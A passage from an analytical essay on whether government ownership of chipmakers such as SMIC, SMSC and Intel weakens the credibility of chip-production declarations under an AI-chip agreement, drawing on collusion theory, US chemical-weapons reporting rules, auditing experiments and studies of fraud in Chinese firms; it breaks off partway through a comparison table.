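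The government probably can't be sure of getting all three sources to confirm whatever it declares. It is more realistic to assume that it has some chance of succeeding, and that the sources are independent when it fails. Suppose an independent source confirms a true declaration 90% of the time and a false one 30% of the time. The table gives the probability that the declaration is true after three confirmations.

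| Chance that the government coordinates the sources | Probability that the declaration is true |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99% |
| 10% | 96% |
| 40% | 89% |
| 50% | 87% |
| 100% | 80% |

Adding more sources of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. If there is a 10% chance that the sources are coordinating, the odds can never pass 40 to 1, a probability of just under 98%, no matter how many agree.

All these numbers are invented, but they show why the effect of ownership depends on what the government could do without it. If ownership raises the chance of coordination from 10% to 50%, it lowers the final probability by nine percentage points. If the government could already coordinate private firms 40% of the time, raising that chance to 50% lowers the final probability by only two points.

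A source can also be independent enough to detect one kind of misreporting but not the other. Suppose the initial 20% chance that the declaration is false is split equally between deception by a firm or city and deception by the central government. Confirmations from three central audits, each three times as likely to confirm true figures as figures falsified by a firm or city, almost rule out the first kind of deception. But they provide no evidence about the second if the auditors would confirm whatever the central government chose to declare. The probability that the declaration is true then rises from 80% to 88.5%, and further central audits can't raise it above 88.9%.

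### How collusion spoils a supervisor's report

Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) explains why a supervisor might pass on a report he knows to be false. In the model, an agent does the work, a principal wants information about it, and a supervisor can obtain that information. For example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty. An engineer tests a sample and reports the faults to the principal, who can see only that the parts have arrived. The engineer can report fewer faults than he found.

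If the principal can observe every payment between the engineer and the worker, he can get the truth cheaply. He pays the engineer a fixed wage, so that the engineer gains nothing by lying, and pays the worker less when the engineer reports more faults. The scheme fails if the engineer and the worker can make secret deals. The worker does the engineer a favour in return for a clean report, and then no longer has a reason to be careful. In this extreme case, the engineer's reports are worthless and the principal would do better not to employ him. If the principal has some other evidence of quality, he can tie the engineer's pay to it, and supervision becomes useful again.

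The favours are seldom money, because money leaves evidence. Tirole's examples include jobs for former officials, votes and the absence of strikes. People can rely on such favours more easily when they deal with each other for years, so he argued that long relationships inside an organisation can make its information worse. Economists had usually seen such relationships as an advantage.

A chip declaration fits the model in two ways. If the worry is that a government will deceive the other parties, those parties are the principal, the government is the supervisor and the fab is the agent. Unlike an engineer on a fixed wage, a government that owns part of the fab has a stake in the business it reports on. It also has no need to hide favours to the fab and its managers, because an owner is expected to provide capital and promote managers.

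If the worry is that a city will deceive the central government, the central government is the principal and the city is the supervisor. Owning a fab makes such deception easier, because the city wants the fab to look successful and may have worked with its managers for years. Tirole advises a principal in this position to bypass the supervisor and check directly. A central stake makes deception harder by giving the central government one way to do this. For instance, the Big Fund's 32.6% of SMSC could give central officials information that has not passed through Shanghai, whose two funds hold 19.2%.

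Tirole applied the model to public firms too. Citizens in effect own them but know little about them, and the officials who supervise them on the citizens' behalf may side with the firms. He thought this might explain why public firms often seem harder to control than private ones, though he called his conclusions tentative. He also doubted that officials know less about such firms than private shareholders would. His remedies included independent auditors and civil servants who change posts often, but he admitted that these only move the problem, because someone must then "take care of the caretakers".

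A supervisor can also agree with a fab not to inspect it. An official who never asks for the fab's test data can truthfully report that he has seen nothing wrong. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, added this possibility to Tirole's model and found that the principal can ignore it when supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. Fabs keep records automatically, so supervision should meet that condition for anyone with access to the records.

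Another defence is to divide the supervision. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, showed that splitting tasks and monitoring among several self-interested regulators can limit the harm any one of them does. China's chip holdings are already split between CICT, the Big Fund and several cities, so a fab that wanted to hide its yields might have to win over more than one of these owners. The division would help much less against an order from the national leadership, which all of them would be expected to follow.

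### Whether an owner's firm has less to fear

A fine on a state-owned firm partly moves the state's own money between accounts. But people decide what the firm reports, and an owner can punish them in ways a regulator usually can't. Zeng (2017), in *State Ownership and Regulatory Costs*, notes that a state can use appointments, promotions and pay to influence the managers of its firms. China's asset-supervision agency, for example, penalises managers of centrally owned firms for breaches of the law that cause serious casualties or pollution. A manager could therefore have more to fear from deceiving such an owner than from deceiving an outside regulator.

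If the state ordered the deception, the manager of a state-owned firm has nothing to fear from the state. But a private firm that lied at its government's request would be just as safe from that government. The third premise is therefore doubtful when the firm is the one deceiving, and when the state is, it applies equally to state-owned and private firms.

A government may have more to fear from a false declaration if it owns the firm. When inspectors find false figures from a private company, its government can blame the company, prosecute the managers and remain in the agreement. That excuse is less convincing from an owner with a seat on the board, so a government should be more careful about signing its own firms' figures. China's central government could still claim that the firms had deceived it, because SMIC says it has no controlling shareholder and the Shenzhen fabs reportedly belong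 to a city company.

Having no excuse can also give officials a reason to hide a fab's deception. If they learn after signing a declaration that the fab deceived them, correcting it reveals how badly they supervised the fab. Tirole suggested that a colonel may cover up for his regiment for this reason. The firm's lie can then become the government's, even though nobody in the government planned to deceive anyone.

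### What an owner can find out and enforce

Zeng makes the best case that state ownership can improve a government's information. Regulating a private firm is hard because officials have to write rules for circumstances they can't fully foresee, detect violations and stop firms from exploiting gaps in the rules. Governments with little regulatory experience do this badly, especially in new industries, and Zeng argues that owning the firm can then be easier than regulating it.

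Zeng's example is a water company that charges prices based on its costs. A private company has a reason to exaggerate those costs, so the regulator has to go through its accounts. A state that owns the company can separate employees' pay from the company's profits, which weakens the employees' reason to exaggerate. Errors also matter less, because if the price is too high, the extra money works like a tax, and if it is too low, the state can make up the difference with a subsidy. Ownership also gives the state more information and more power over managers.

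The same reasoning could apply to chips. A duty to report yields for an international agreement would be new to regulators everywhere, and the central government might get accurate figures sooner from a firm whose managers it helps to choose. But Zeng also describes drawbacks of state ownership. Managers with several goals can use one to excuse failure at another, and they expect the state to rescue them if they run out of money. A fab manager might blame poor yields on training engineers or replacing foreign machines, and central officials would struggle to tell whether this was true. Zeng also thinks it unclear whether state-owned firms are more likely than private ones to win over their regulators, since both can do it.

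Zeng compares state ownership to vertical integration, in which a company buys its supplier instead of relying on a contract. Tirole's warning about long relationships was also about vertical integration, so the two seem to disagree. Much of the difference arises because Zeng mostly describes a state that deals directly with a firm, while Tirole puts a supervisor between them. Zeng's reasoning better suits the central government's own stakes, and Tirole's better suits fabs that a city owns and supervises on the central government's behalf.

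Zeng's argument assumes that the owner wants the truth, which is a more serious limit for the other parties to an agreement. In the water example, the state has no one to deceive. With chips, a central government can use its power over managers to get accurate figures or, if it wants to mislead the other parties, to have managers supply false ones.

### Whether the central government needs shares to deceive

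A government signs and answers for its declaration whoever owns the fabs, and any motive it has to hide AI chips is just as strong when the owners are private. It can also put pressure on private firms. Even Huawei, which has no formal state shareholder, depends on official favour and would find it hard to refuse an order to change its figures, particularly if officials cited national security. This situation corresponds to the case in the table where state ownership raises the chance of coordination from 40% to 50%.

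This is a strong objection to trusting a declaration about a private Chinese fab much more than one about SMIC. State ownership may still help a government deceive, because fewer people need to know. A private firm's founder, investors and lawyers might all hear of an unusual request, and any of them could leak it. The state can approach its own firm through directors who already work for state bodies. This advantage to the government is greater in a country where a private firm can take the government to court and expect to survive, because state ownership there removes private owners' real power to refuse.

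State ownership makes a declaration less believable only to the extent that it puts under one authority people who could and would otherwise have contradicted the figures, and whose evidence outsiders can't replace. The loss of credibility is small if the government could have silenced those people anyway. It is larger if the state owns both a fab and the firms that count its products, or if the city that owns a fab also checks its figures for the central government. Direct ownership by the central government may make the figures more reliable by making it harder for firms and cities to deceive it, but it doesn't protect the other parties from deception by the central government.

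## How private firms are made to report truthfully

A government that owns no part of a chipmaker still needs accurate figures from it before signing a declaration. The United States has collected figures for its own declarations from its chemical industry since 2000 under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty bans chemical weapons and obliges its members to declare factories that handle certain chemicals with peaceful uses. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) receives the declarations and sends inspectors.

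### From a chemical plant to a national declaration

An American company that made 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol last year would have to declare it to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that also enforces export controls. Thiodiglycol is a solvent for inks and dyes, but it can also be used to make mustard gas. Under BIS's *Part 713*, a site must file a declaration if any plant on it made, processed or consumed more than one tonne of the chemical in any of the last three calendar years. The threshold is 100 kilograms for some more dangerous chemicals and one kilogram for BZ, an incapacitating agent.

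The company declares last year's production to the nearest 10 kilograms, along with large imports and exports by country, and attaches a signed certification. In a separate filing, it forecasts next year's production, which officials can compare with the next declaration. The government then adds the company's trade figures to those of traders and undeclared sites to calculate national totals for the OPCW.

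The company must keep the records that support its figures for five years. BIS's *Part 721* extends this duty to records of chemicals moving into, around and out of any site that inspectors may visit. If the company stores digital copies, its system must preserve the original image and log every change, who made it and when. Anyone altering last year's production figure would have to make the delivery, storage and shipping records match.

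Inspectors may visit this site because it made more than 10 tonnes, ten times the threshold for declaring. Under BIS's *Part 716*, the company has four hours after notification to consent, and if it doesn't, BIS seeks a warrant. OPCW inspectors arrive with a BIS escort and hear a briefing of at most three hours. They can examine storage areas, feed lines, reaction vessels, laboratories and waste treatment, take photographs and samples, and interview staff. The company must show them the documents it used to prepare its declaration, so inspectors can check the figures against the original records as well as the government's summary.

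The government keeps some control over what inspectors see. The leader of the American escort decides whether a request for access is reasonable, and inspectors can't see technology under military export controls without official permission. The thresholds for declarations and routine inspections also leave gaps. A plant that made 800 kilograms of thiodiglycol and consumed another 300 would declare nothing, because neither quantity is over a tonne. A site that made five tonnes would file a declaration but wouldn't face routine inspections.

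BIS's *Part 719* sets penalties for companies that willfully fail to file, keep records or admit inspectors. It still lists the original maximum fines of $5,000 for reporting and record-keeping violations and $25,000 for obstructing an inspection, but inflation adjustments have raised them to $9,624 and $48,119, according to eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*. Each day of obstruction counts as a separate violation. These 2025 amounts still apply because a government shutdown left officials without the price data for a new adjustment, as Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* explains. Knowing violations can also bring up to a year in prison. Prosecutors can charge a filing with false figures under the general federal law against false statements to the government, which carries up to five years.

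Fines this small would not deter a chipmaker. The same list of penalties allows $374,474 for a breach of export-control law, 39 times the maximum for a missing chemical report. The fab in the earlier example understated its yield and left 64,000 good dies unrecorded each month. At a profit of only $100 each, those dies would earn it $6.4 million a month. A chip version of these rules would have to rely on prison terms for managers and on inspectors who read the fab's own test data.

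### Reporting rules for chips and computing

American rules on computing have been much less stable. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing powerful AI models or holding large computing clusters. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent known developers a compulsory survey in January 2024. That September it proposed a permanent reporting system in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024).

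The proposal covered training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations and clusters with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so a cluster would have needed roughly

10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 10⁵,

or 100,000 such chips. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies passed either limit. They would have notified it every quarter of current activities and of plans for the next six months, then answered its questions within 30 days. A company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row.

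BIS based the proposal on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, but the proposed rule included no routine inspections or outside audits. BIS would have returned incomplete answers for correction within 14 days, which would have caught missing information more reliably than false information. The rule also covered users of chips, so a fab would not have had to report anything about its wafers.

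The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. President Trump repealed Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the instruction behind the rule. Earlier that month, the outgoing administration had published the AI Diffusion Rule. It limited chip imports for most countries but offered ways to earn larger allowances, some of which required strict reporting, as Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes. Companies were to comply from 15 May 2025, but the head of BIS told enforcement staff to ignore the rule, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Freifeld (2026) reported that a planned replacement was withdrawn in March 2026, which a former official attributed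 to disagreements within the administration.

Narrower duties did take effect. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that foreign data centres must keep inventory logs and report twice a year if BIS has approved them to receive American chips without individual licences. BIS does not require such logs from exporters in general. In January 2025 it issued a rule for contract chipmakers that presumes an advanced processor die to be a restricted AI chip. One way to overcome the presumption is for an approved packaging company to attest that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. This is close to the check that an agreement on production would need, because a second company vouches for what left the fab, but it covers only the type of chip and not the number made.

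Private companies can also cheat under rules like these. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to the indictment, they deceived inspectors with non-working replica servers with the right labels and serial numbers, and one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm. *Near-Term Verification Methods* recommends that inspectors check the identity of company representatives and test whether the equipment runs. An inspector in a fab should likewise ask to see a production line operating.

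### Who would expose a private firm's lie

The chemical rules work partly because BIS gains nothing when a chemical company sells more. A regulator without a financial stake doesn't lose money by exposing a firm's false reports, though it can still protect a firm that is important to the country. A private firm may also have investors, auditors, competitors and employees with reasons to object to false figures. How useful these people are depends on whether the firm is exaggerating its output or hiding some of it.

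Investors are better at catching exaggeration than concealment. In the United States, shareholders can sue a company that misled them if they lose money when the truth comes out. A chipmaker that claimed a 70% yield when it had 40% would face that risk. Under a production cap, though, a chipmaker would be tempted to hide chips, and its shareholders might profit from the secret sales. The company's accounts would still provide an indirect check, because a company that declared fewer chips than it sold would have to either leave the extra revenue out of its books or explain it. Published totals are too coarse to reveal the hidden sales. Intel's *Form 10-Q* (2026), for instance, reports US$16.1 billion of revenue for one quarter and US$12.5 billion of inventories. An auditor with access to invoices and stock records could check for them in much more detail.

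Unlike a cheating firm's shareholders, its competitors have an interest in exposing it. If each fab had a share of a fixed total, hidden chips would take sales from firms that obeyed the limit. Competitors share customers and machine suppliers and hire one another's engineers, so they may hear rumours of an undeclared production line. They are a good source of tips but would rarely have the records to prove them.

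Employees have the best evidence of false reporting, but they also risk the most by revealing it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Chaudhry (2024), in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, asked BIS to add a confidential channel for workers at AI companies and a registry of large collections of chips. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, protects some employees of AI developers who report catastrophic risks. None of these measures was designed to cover fab output. They also depend on courts being willing to rule against an important company, so private ownership alone wouldn't give a fab's engineers the same protection everywhere.

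### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Companies usually choose and pay their own outside auditors, which may make audits a weaker remedy for false reporting than they seem. In *Truth-telling by third-party auditors and the response of polluting firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested how much this arrangement matters in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996 a court order had required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year and sent the readings to the state regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications and recertification every two years, they could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike them off for inaccurate work. Yet plants told the researchers they could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, when a proper audit cost between 20,000 and 40,000, so some auditors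 had probably not taken all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized plants in 2009 and 2010, about nine-tenths of them in textiles. The researchers left 240 under the existing system and changed three things for the other 233:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- They had independent engineers repeat the measurements after a random 20% of visits.

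In the second year they also paid the most accurate auditors more. To find out how false the ordinary reports were, they had engineers repeat some measurements in both groups, typically within a week of the audit.

Dishonest auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. The table shows the share of readings for particulates (dust and soot in chimney gas) that fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

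| Who chose and paid the auditor | Auditors' readings | Independent readings | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plant | 73% | 19% | 54 points |
| The researchers | 39% | 14% | 25 points |

The reform cut the excess by more than half, and plants under the new system then reduced their pollution. Because the researchers introduced the changes together, nobody can separate the effect of random assignment from that of better pay or the fear of a second measurement. The remaining 25 points suggest that independence on these terms didn't make every auditor honest.

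In a separate part of the experiment, the researchers increased government inspections from about two to four a year. Inspectors cited more plants for violations, but preliminary results showed no significant fall in pollution. Duflo and colleagues thought this was because several steps still separated an inspection from punishment. More inspections of a fab might achieve equally little if the parties to an agreement had not settled the consequences of a bad finding.

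The experiment also did not make reporting more complete. In each group and each year, between 26% and 36% of plants submitted no audit, and many of those plants went unpunished.

Intel's arrangements with its accounting firm, EY, have some of the same protections. Independent directors, not managers, choose the firm, and a public oversight board inspects its work, much as the engineers rechecked the readings in Gujarat. EY also changed the partner in charge in 2025. But Intel still pays EY, and Intel's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026) counts EY's long service as an advantage because it brings lower fees and deeper knowledge of the company. Tirole's model gives a reason to worry about such long relationships.

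For chip declarations, the nearest equivalent to the Gujarat reform would be an international body that assigned auditors to fabs and paid them with contributions from all parties. If a national fund paid them instead, the auditors would not depend on the fab for their income, but they would still depend on the state making the declaration. Random assignment would also be harder than in Gujarat, because there are so few leading-edge fabs and hardly anyone outside the industry understands their records. Auditors might hope for consulting work from the same companies later. Banning such work for some years would help, but it would make qualified people harder to recruit.

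### Government stakes in Intel, TSMC and Rapidus

Chinese state firms differ from private firms elsewhere in degree, since the US government also owns part of Intel. In August 2025 it agreed to convert US$8.9 billion of support for Intel into 433.3 million shares, then 9.9% of the company. Intel has issued many new shares since, and had 5,044 million outstanding in July 2026, so the full allotment would now come to about 8.5%. The government held less than that, because Intel was still handing over the last of the shares as it received federal payments. The government can buy up to another 240.5 million shares if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chipmaking business.

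Each share carries one vote, but the government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. The government has no board seat and no special right to information. Of the 11 directors Intel nominated in 2026, ten come from business and one is the president of a public university. The Big Fund has a much stronger position at SMIC because it has nominees on the board.

| Firm | Government holder | Stake | Directors linked to the holder |
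|---|---|---|---|
| SMSC, December 2025 agreement | Chinese central and city funds | 51.8% directly | A minority |
| SMIC, June 2026 | Several Chinese state bodies | At least 24.5% | 4 of 9 |
| Intel, July 2026 | US Commerce Department | About 8.5% once fully issued | None of 11 |
| TSMC | Taiwan's National Development Fund | About 6.4% | 1 of 10 |

TSMC began as something close to a state project. Taiwan's government supplied almost half its founding capital in 1987, and a government fund still has a representative on the board. Japan has mostly used subsidies to support Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips. A law passed in 2025 also allows a state agency to buy shares in Rapidus. The government's plan included a "golden share", which lets the state veto certain major decisions regardless of how many ordinary shares it holds, so ownership percentages alone would not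 show that power.

Even a small stake can give a government a large financial interest. The American holding in Intel was worth about US$36 billion in April 2026, a paper gain of almost US$27 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Government Stake in Intel Has Jumped 300% to $36 Billion* (2026). The article also reports that President Trump called for the removal of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, before Tan won over the White House and secured the investment. The government was therefore pressing Intel's leadership before it owned any shares, as Milhaupt and Zheng would have expected.

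The Commerce Department holds the Intel shares and also oversees BIS. If the United States copied its chemical rules for chips, one department would own part of Intel, collect its figures, escort the foreign inspectors and decide whether their requests were reasonable. Other parties could fairly object, even though the government has promised to be a passive shareholder. Moving the reporting office to a department without chip shares would remove the most direct conflict of interest, although both departments would still answer to the same president.

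### One rule for every chipmaker

An agreement could impose stricter checks on any chipmaker whose government owns more than a set percentage. A threshold of 10% would cover SMIC but not Intel or TSMC, so China would probably regard it as aimed at China. A threshold of 5% would cover all three, but governments could get around it by selling a few shares, lending money instead of buying equity, or keeping only a golden share. No threshold would cover Huawei, which has no formal state shareholder. A threshold would also be a poor measure of risk, because misreporting can have causes unrelated to state ownership, as it did among the Gujarat auditors.

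The chemical rules suggest a better basis. When inspectors decide how often to return to a site like the thiodiglycol plant, they consider how toxic its chemicals are, how much it stores, how much it can produce and how easily it could switch to making weapons. They do not consider who owns it. For fabs, the corresponding factors would be the process generation, the capacity and how easily a line could switch from phone processors to AI chips. The American exemption for government plants also depends on who operates a plant rather than who owns it. The regulations exempt some plants that federal departments run themselves, but they cover a plant that the government owns and leases to a company free to decide what to make there.

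Even under the same rules, SMSC's figures would deserve less confidence than Intel's. American courts, paid whistleblowers and a critical press can expose false figures from Intel, and an agreement could not create any of these for SMSC. If negotiators designed checks that relied on this domestic scrutiny, they would learn too little about fabs in China. It would be safer to design the checks for a country where no one inside can contradict the government, and then apply them to every fab. American and Taiwanese firms would face some unnecessary inspections and have their trade secrets exposed to more people, but China is unlikely to accept intrusive visits to SMSC if Intel is exempt.

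A uniform rule can still account for ownership where it affects the evidence. Each government could disclose its shares, board seats and vetoes in chipmakers, packaging plants and audit firms. Inspectors would do more of their own counting wherever one owner, state or private, controls both a fab and the plant that counts its dies. This would often apply to TSMC, which packages many of the AI processors it makes, and to Samsung, which makes and packages both processors and memory.

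## Evidence on how regulators treat state-owned firms

Governments apply many of the same rules to public bodies and private companies, so researchers can compare how often each group breaks them and how regulators respond. These comparisons help test the claim that regulators treat a firm more leniently when the same government owns it. Nobody has made such a comparison for chip production figures. The closest evidence concerns American environmental rules, fraud in Chinese company accounts, and Chinese pollution data.

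### American power plants, hospitals and water utilities

Konisky and Teodoro's *When Governments Regulate Governments* examines compliance with two American laws. The Clean Air Act data cover 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11% of the plants and 18% of the hospitals. The Safe Drinking Water Act data cover 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned about 89% of the utilities.

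They chose industries in which public and private operators do much the same work. Comparing a city's waste incinerator with a private aluminium smelter would have confused the effect of ownership with that of plant type. They also adjusted for earlier violations, local poverty and unemployment, and differences between states and years.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones |
|---|---|
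| Any breach of the air rules in a year | 9% more likely |
| High-priority breach of the air rules | 20% more likely |
| Health violations at water utilities | 14% more violations |
| Monitoring violations at water utilities | 29% more violations |
| Fine for breaking the air rules | 20% less likely |
| Any punitive measure for breaking the air rules | 1% less likely (not statistically significant) |
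| Formal action against a water utility in violation | 3 percentage points less likely (not statistically significant) |

The percentages make the effect on air violations look larger than it is. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals broke the air rules in a typical year, and public ownership raised that chance by only about one percentage point.

The evidence that regulators go easier on public bodies comes almost entirely from fines. Regulators were about as likely to take some action, even if only a warning letter, against a public plant or hospital as against a private one, but they were less likely to fine the public one. Konisky and Teodoro also count the water result as evidence of leniency, because their data cover nearly every large utility in the country. That interpretation is generous, since a difference of this size could easily arise by chance.

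### Failures to measure and report

A water utility commits a monitoring violation if it takes too few samples, analyses them badly, reports a problem late or fails to tell the public. This is the table's closest match to a fab filing incomplete production figures or none. The average utility had 0.69 monitoring violations a year, and public ownership added about 0.18. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* describes public utilities as 29% more likely to commit such violations, but the 29% refers to the number of violations, not the chance of having any.

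Monitoring violations are also better evidence about the effect of ownership than health violations, because a missing sample is mostly the management's fault, while a polluted river can cause a health violation even at a well-run utility.

These violations don't show that public utilities lied. A utility may skip a test because it is short of staff. The records are incomplete, since federal auditors found in 2011 that states did not report all violations to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Konisky and Teodoro think any bias would hide more violations by public utilities than by private ones, which would make the true gap wider than 29%. For a chip agreement, the comparison is most useful for late and missing filings, which the other parties would notice anyway if they knew the fab existed. It is much less useful for a false yield in a declaration that arrives on time.

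The result may not extend to other industries. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the air comparison to all large facilities the EPA tracks, public ones still had more violations, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. They attributed this to the variety of the facilities. A fab differs from a hospital at least as much as the added facilities do.

### Why penalties bite less on public bodies

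Standard theories of regulation assume that a firm obeys a rule when obeying is less of a burden than the likely punishment. Konisky and Teodoro argue that public ownership changes both the burden and the punishment. A private water company can usually recover the cost of new equipment from its customers, but the manager of a city utility needs politicians to approve higher water rates, and voters may punish politicians who do. Obeying is therefore harder for the public manager even if the equipment costs the same.

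A public body also has less to lose by breaking the rules. It has few competitors that could take its customers and no share price that could fall, and it can ask politicians for help. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, lost a series of disputes with officials and in the courts over its Tellico Dam, then obtained an exemption through legislation.

Regulators may have their own reasons to be lenient with publicly owned bodies. A fine on a city utility falls on the residents the regulator is supposed to protect. Closure, the most severe penalty, isn't a credible threat against a body that provides an essential service. Konisky and Teodoro note that the EPA could hardly put the US Navy out of business. Officials may also sympathise with public managers who struggle to raise money. These reasons are all plausible, but the data cover only violations and penalties,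 so they can't show which reasons matter.

The explanation only partly fits a Chinese chipmaker. SMIC sells chips for profit and can raise money by issuing shares, so it doesn't need voters to approve the cost of keeping good records. The point about closure fits much better, because China's government would not shut down the fabs that make its most advanced chips. But it would protect those fabs whoever owned them, because they are important. The American government would be just as reluctant to close Intel.

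According to Indiana University, Konisky warned against treating the results as a simple argument for privatisation, which can reduce accountability and lead to overspending on infrastructure. He suggested that giving public bodies more help and stronger incentives might also improve compliance.

### How researchers separate fraud from getting caught

Research on Chinese companies is closer to the case of SMIC, because it covers firms that have both state and private shareholders. Its main difficulty is that official records contain only the fraud that regulators discovered:

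share of firms caught = share that commit fraud × share of those that regulators catch.

Suppose that 10 of 100 private firms and 20 of 100 state-owned firms falsify their accounts, and the regulator catches four in each group. The enforcement records look identical, even though the state-owned firms cheat twice as often and are half as likely to be caught when they do.

Wang, Ashton and Liu (2024), in *Does the form of state ownership and political connections influence the incidence*, tried to estimate the two shares separately. They used a bivariate probit, a statistical model that needs some facts about each firm that affect only the decision to cheat and others that affect only the chance of discovery. For example, they assumed that a chief executive who also chairs the board finds it easier to falsify accounts but doesn't attract more investigations, and that unusual swings in the share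 price attract investigators but don't influence the earlier decision to cheat.

An extreme case shows why such facts help. If a collapse in the share price always led to a thorough investigation, regulators would catch every cheat among the firms whose shares had collapsed. Researchers could then compare state-owned and private firms within that group to see which cheated more. In reality, a collapse only makes an investigation more likely, so the model has to estimate undiscovered fraud from the pattern across all firms. The reliability of that estimate depends on the model's assumptions about what affects fraud and what affects its detection.

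### State ownership and fraud in listed Chinese firms

Wang and colleagues collected records of sanctions against non-financial companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2007 to 2018. They read the regulators' reports themselves because commercial databases label many lesser penalties only as "others". Regulators detected fraud in 832 of the 21,848 observations, or 3.8%, where each observation covers one firm in one year. The most common offence was false or insufficient disclosure, such as concealing deals with related companies.

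They found that firms in which the state held more shares were more likely to commit fraud and less likely to get caught. Ownership by local governments was associated with more fraud and less detection, while ownership by the central government was associated with less fraud.

The state held an average of 7.0% of the shares in cases where regulators detected fraud and 9.3% in all other cases. Wang and colleagues also matched firms in which the state held at least 20% with similar firms in which it held less. The rate of detected fraud was about one percentage point lower in the firms with the larger state holdings, a large difference given the average rate of 3.8%. This difference alone could mean that those firms were more honest, and the evidence that they were better protected comes only from the model.

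Wang and colleagues offer a reason for the difference between local and central ownership. The securities regulator's regional offices handle many cases, and their staff have little political standing, so local officials may be able to interfere. Centrally owned firms also face scrutiny from the National Audit Office and the finance ministry. State ownership reduced the chance of detection more in provinces with weak legal institutions, which supports this explanation.

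The result for central ownership is less secure. When Wang and colleagues divided the firms by whether the chief executive or chairman had a political background, central ownership no longer predicted either fraud or detection. Local ownership still did, but only in firms whose leaders lacked one. Wang and colleagues suggest that politically connected managers may avoid fraud because exposure would end their careers. It may also be that connections already protect a firm, so state shares add little protection. This second explanation would better fit Milhaupt and Zheng's view of Chinese business.

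State ownership may make audits less reliable. Firms with more state ownership were more likely to receive a clean audit opinion. Wang and colleagues propose that managers ask officials to pressure auditors who object, though they did not observe such pressure. In Gujarat, plants obtained flattering audits by choosing and paying the auditors, so a clean opinion can be unreliable even without state pressure. But if Wang and colleagues are right, a city that owns a fab could influence one of the few outsiders with access to the fab's accounts.

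After regulators revealed a fraud, investment funds and other institutions reduced their holdings, but state shareholders did not. The state may have had good reasons to keep its shares, and it can punish managers in other ways. Still, a firm faces less pressure from the stock market when its largest owners do not sell.

### Studies that reach different conclusions

Li, Makaew and Winton, in *Cheating in China*, studied enforcement by the same regulator from 1990 to 2010, with ownership data from 2000 onwards. At first sight they found the opposite, with detected misreporting less common in firms with more state ownership. An increase of one standard deviation in the state's holding reduced detected misreporting by 0.32 percentage points, or about a tenth. Larger holdings by the biggest shareholder, whether state or private, also reduced it.

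Separating fraud from detection, however, showed that the two results had different causes. Firms with a large main shareholder committed less fraud, and regulators were more likely to catch the fraud they did commit. State ownership had no significant effect on how much fraud firms committed. State-owned firms appeared more honest only because regulators were less likely to catch their fraud.

State ownership weakens detection except when the state is itself the largest shareholder, because a large holding improves detection by more than state ownership weakens it. By this reasoning, a large state holding is less worrying when one body owns it than when it is split among several. SMIC is closer to the second case, with several state shareholders, the largest of which holds 13.5%.

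Earlier research suggests that the effect also depends on the type of firm. In privatised companies, the shares that the state kept were associated with more enforcement against fraud. In companies that the state still controlled, larger state holdings were associated with less enforcement, which the researchers attributed to political ties between the firms and the regulator. A March 2001 regulation weakened this protection by giving the regulator more power to check listed firms. A determined central government can therefore reduce the leniency shown to state-controlled firms.

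Other early work found that the make-up of the board mattered more for fraud than the type of owner. Li and colleagues objected that this work rested on an arbitrary division between facts about a firm that affect fraud and facts that affect detection. They put everything known in advance into both the fraud and detection parts of their own model, and reserved only later surprises, such as a disastrous fall in the share price, for the detection part.

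Their objection also applies to Wang and colleagues' main model, which uses board measures only to explain fraud and most financial measures only to explain detection. Wang and colleagues got similar results when they used several of the financial measures to explain both, which partly answers the objection, but they still used the board measures only to explain fraud. Li and colleagues' design is more convincing on whether state-owned firms commit more fraud, although their data are older.

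The clearest disagreement comes from *State ownership and securities fraud* (Shi, Aguilera and Wang, 2020), which used the same type of model on a large sample of listed Chinese firms and found that those with more state ownership committed less fraud. Shi, Aguilera and Wang argue that the state puts less pressure on managers to show profits and that the Communist Party sees a public scandal as a threat to its legitimacy. After regulators detected fraud, firms with high state ownership were also more likely to dismiss their chief executives than firms with little or none. This supports Zeng's point that a state can discipline the managers of its own firms in ways a regulator can't.

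| Study | Effect of more state ownership on committing fraud | Effect on getting caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | More fraud under local ownership, less under central | Less likely, especially under local ownership |
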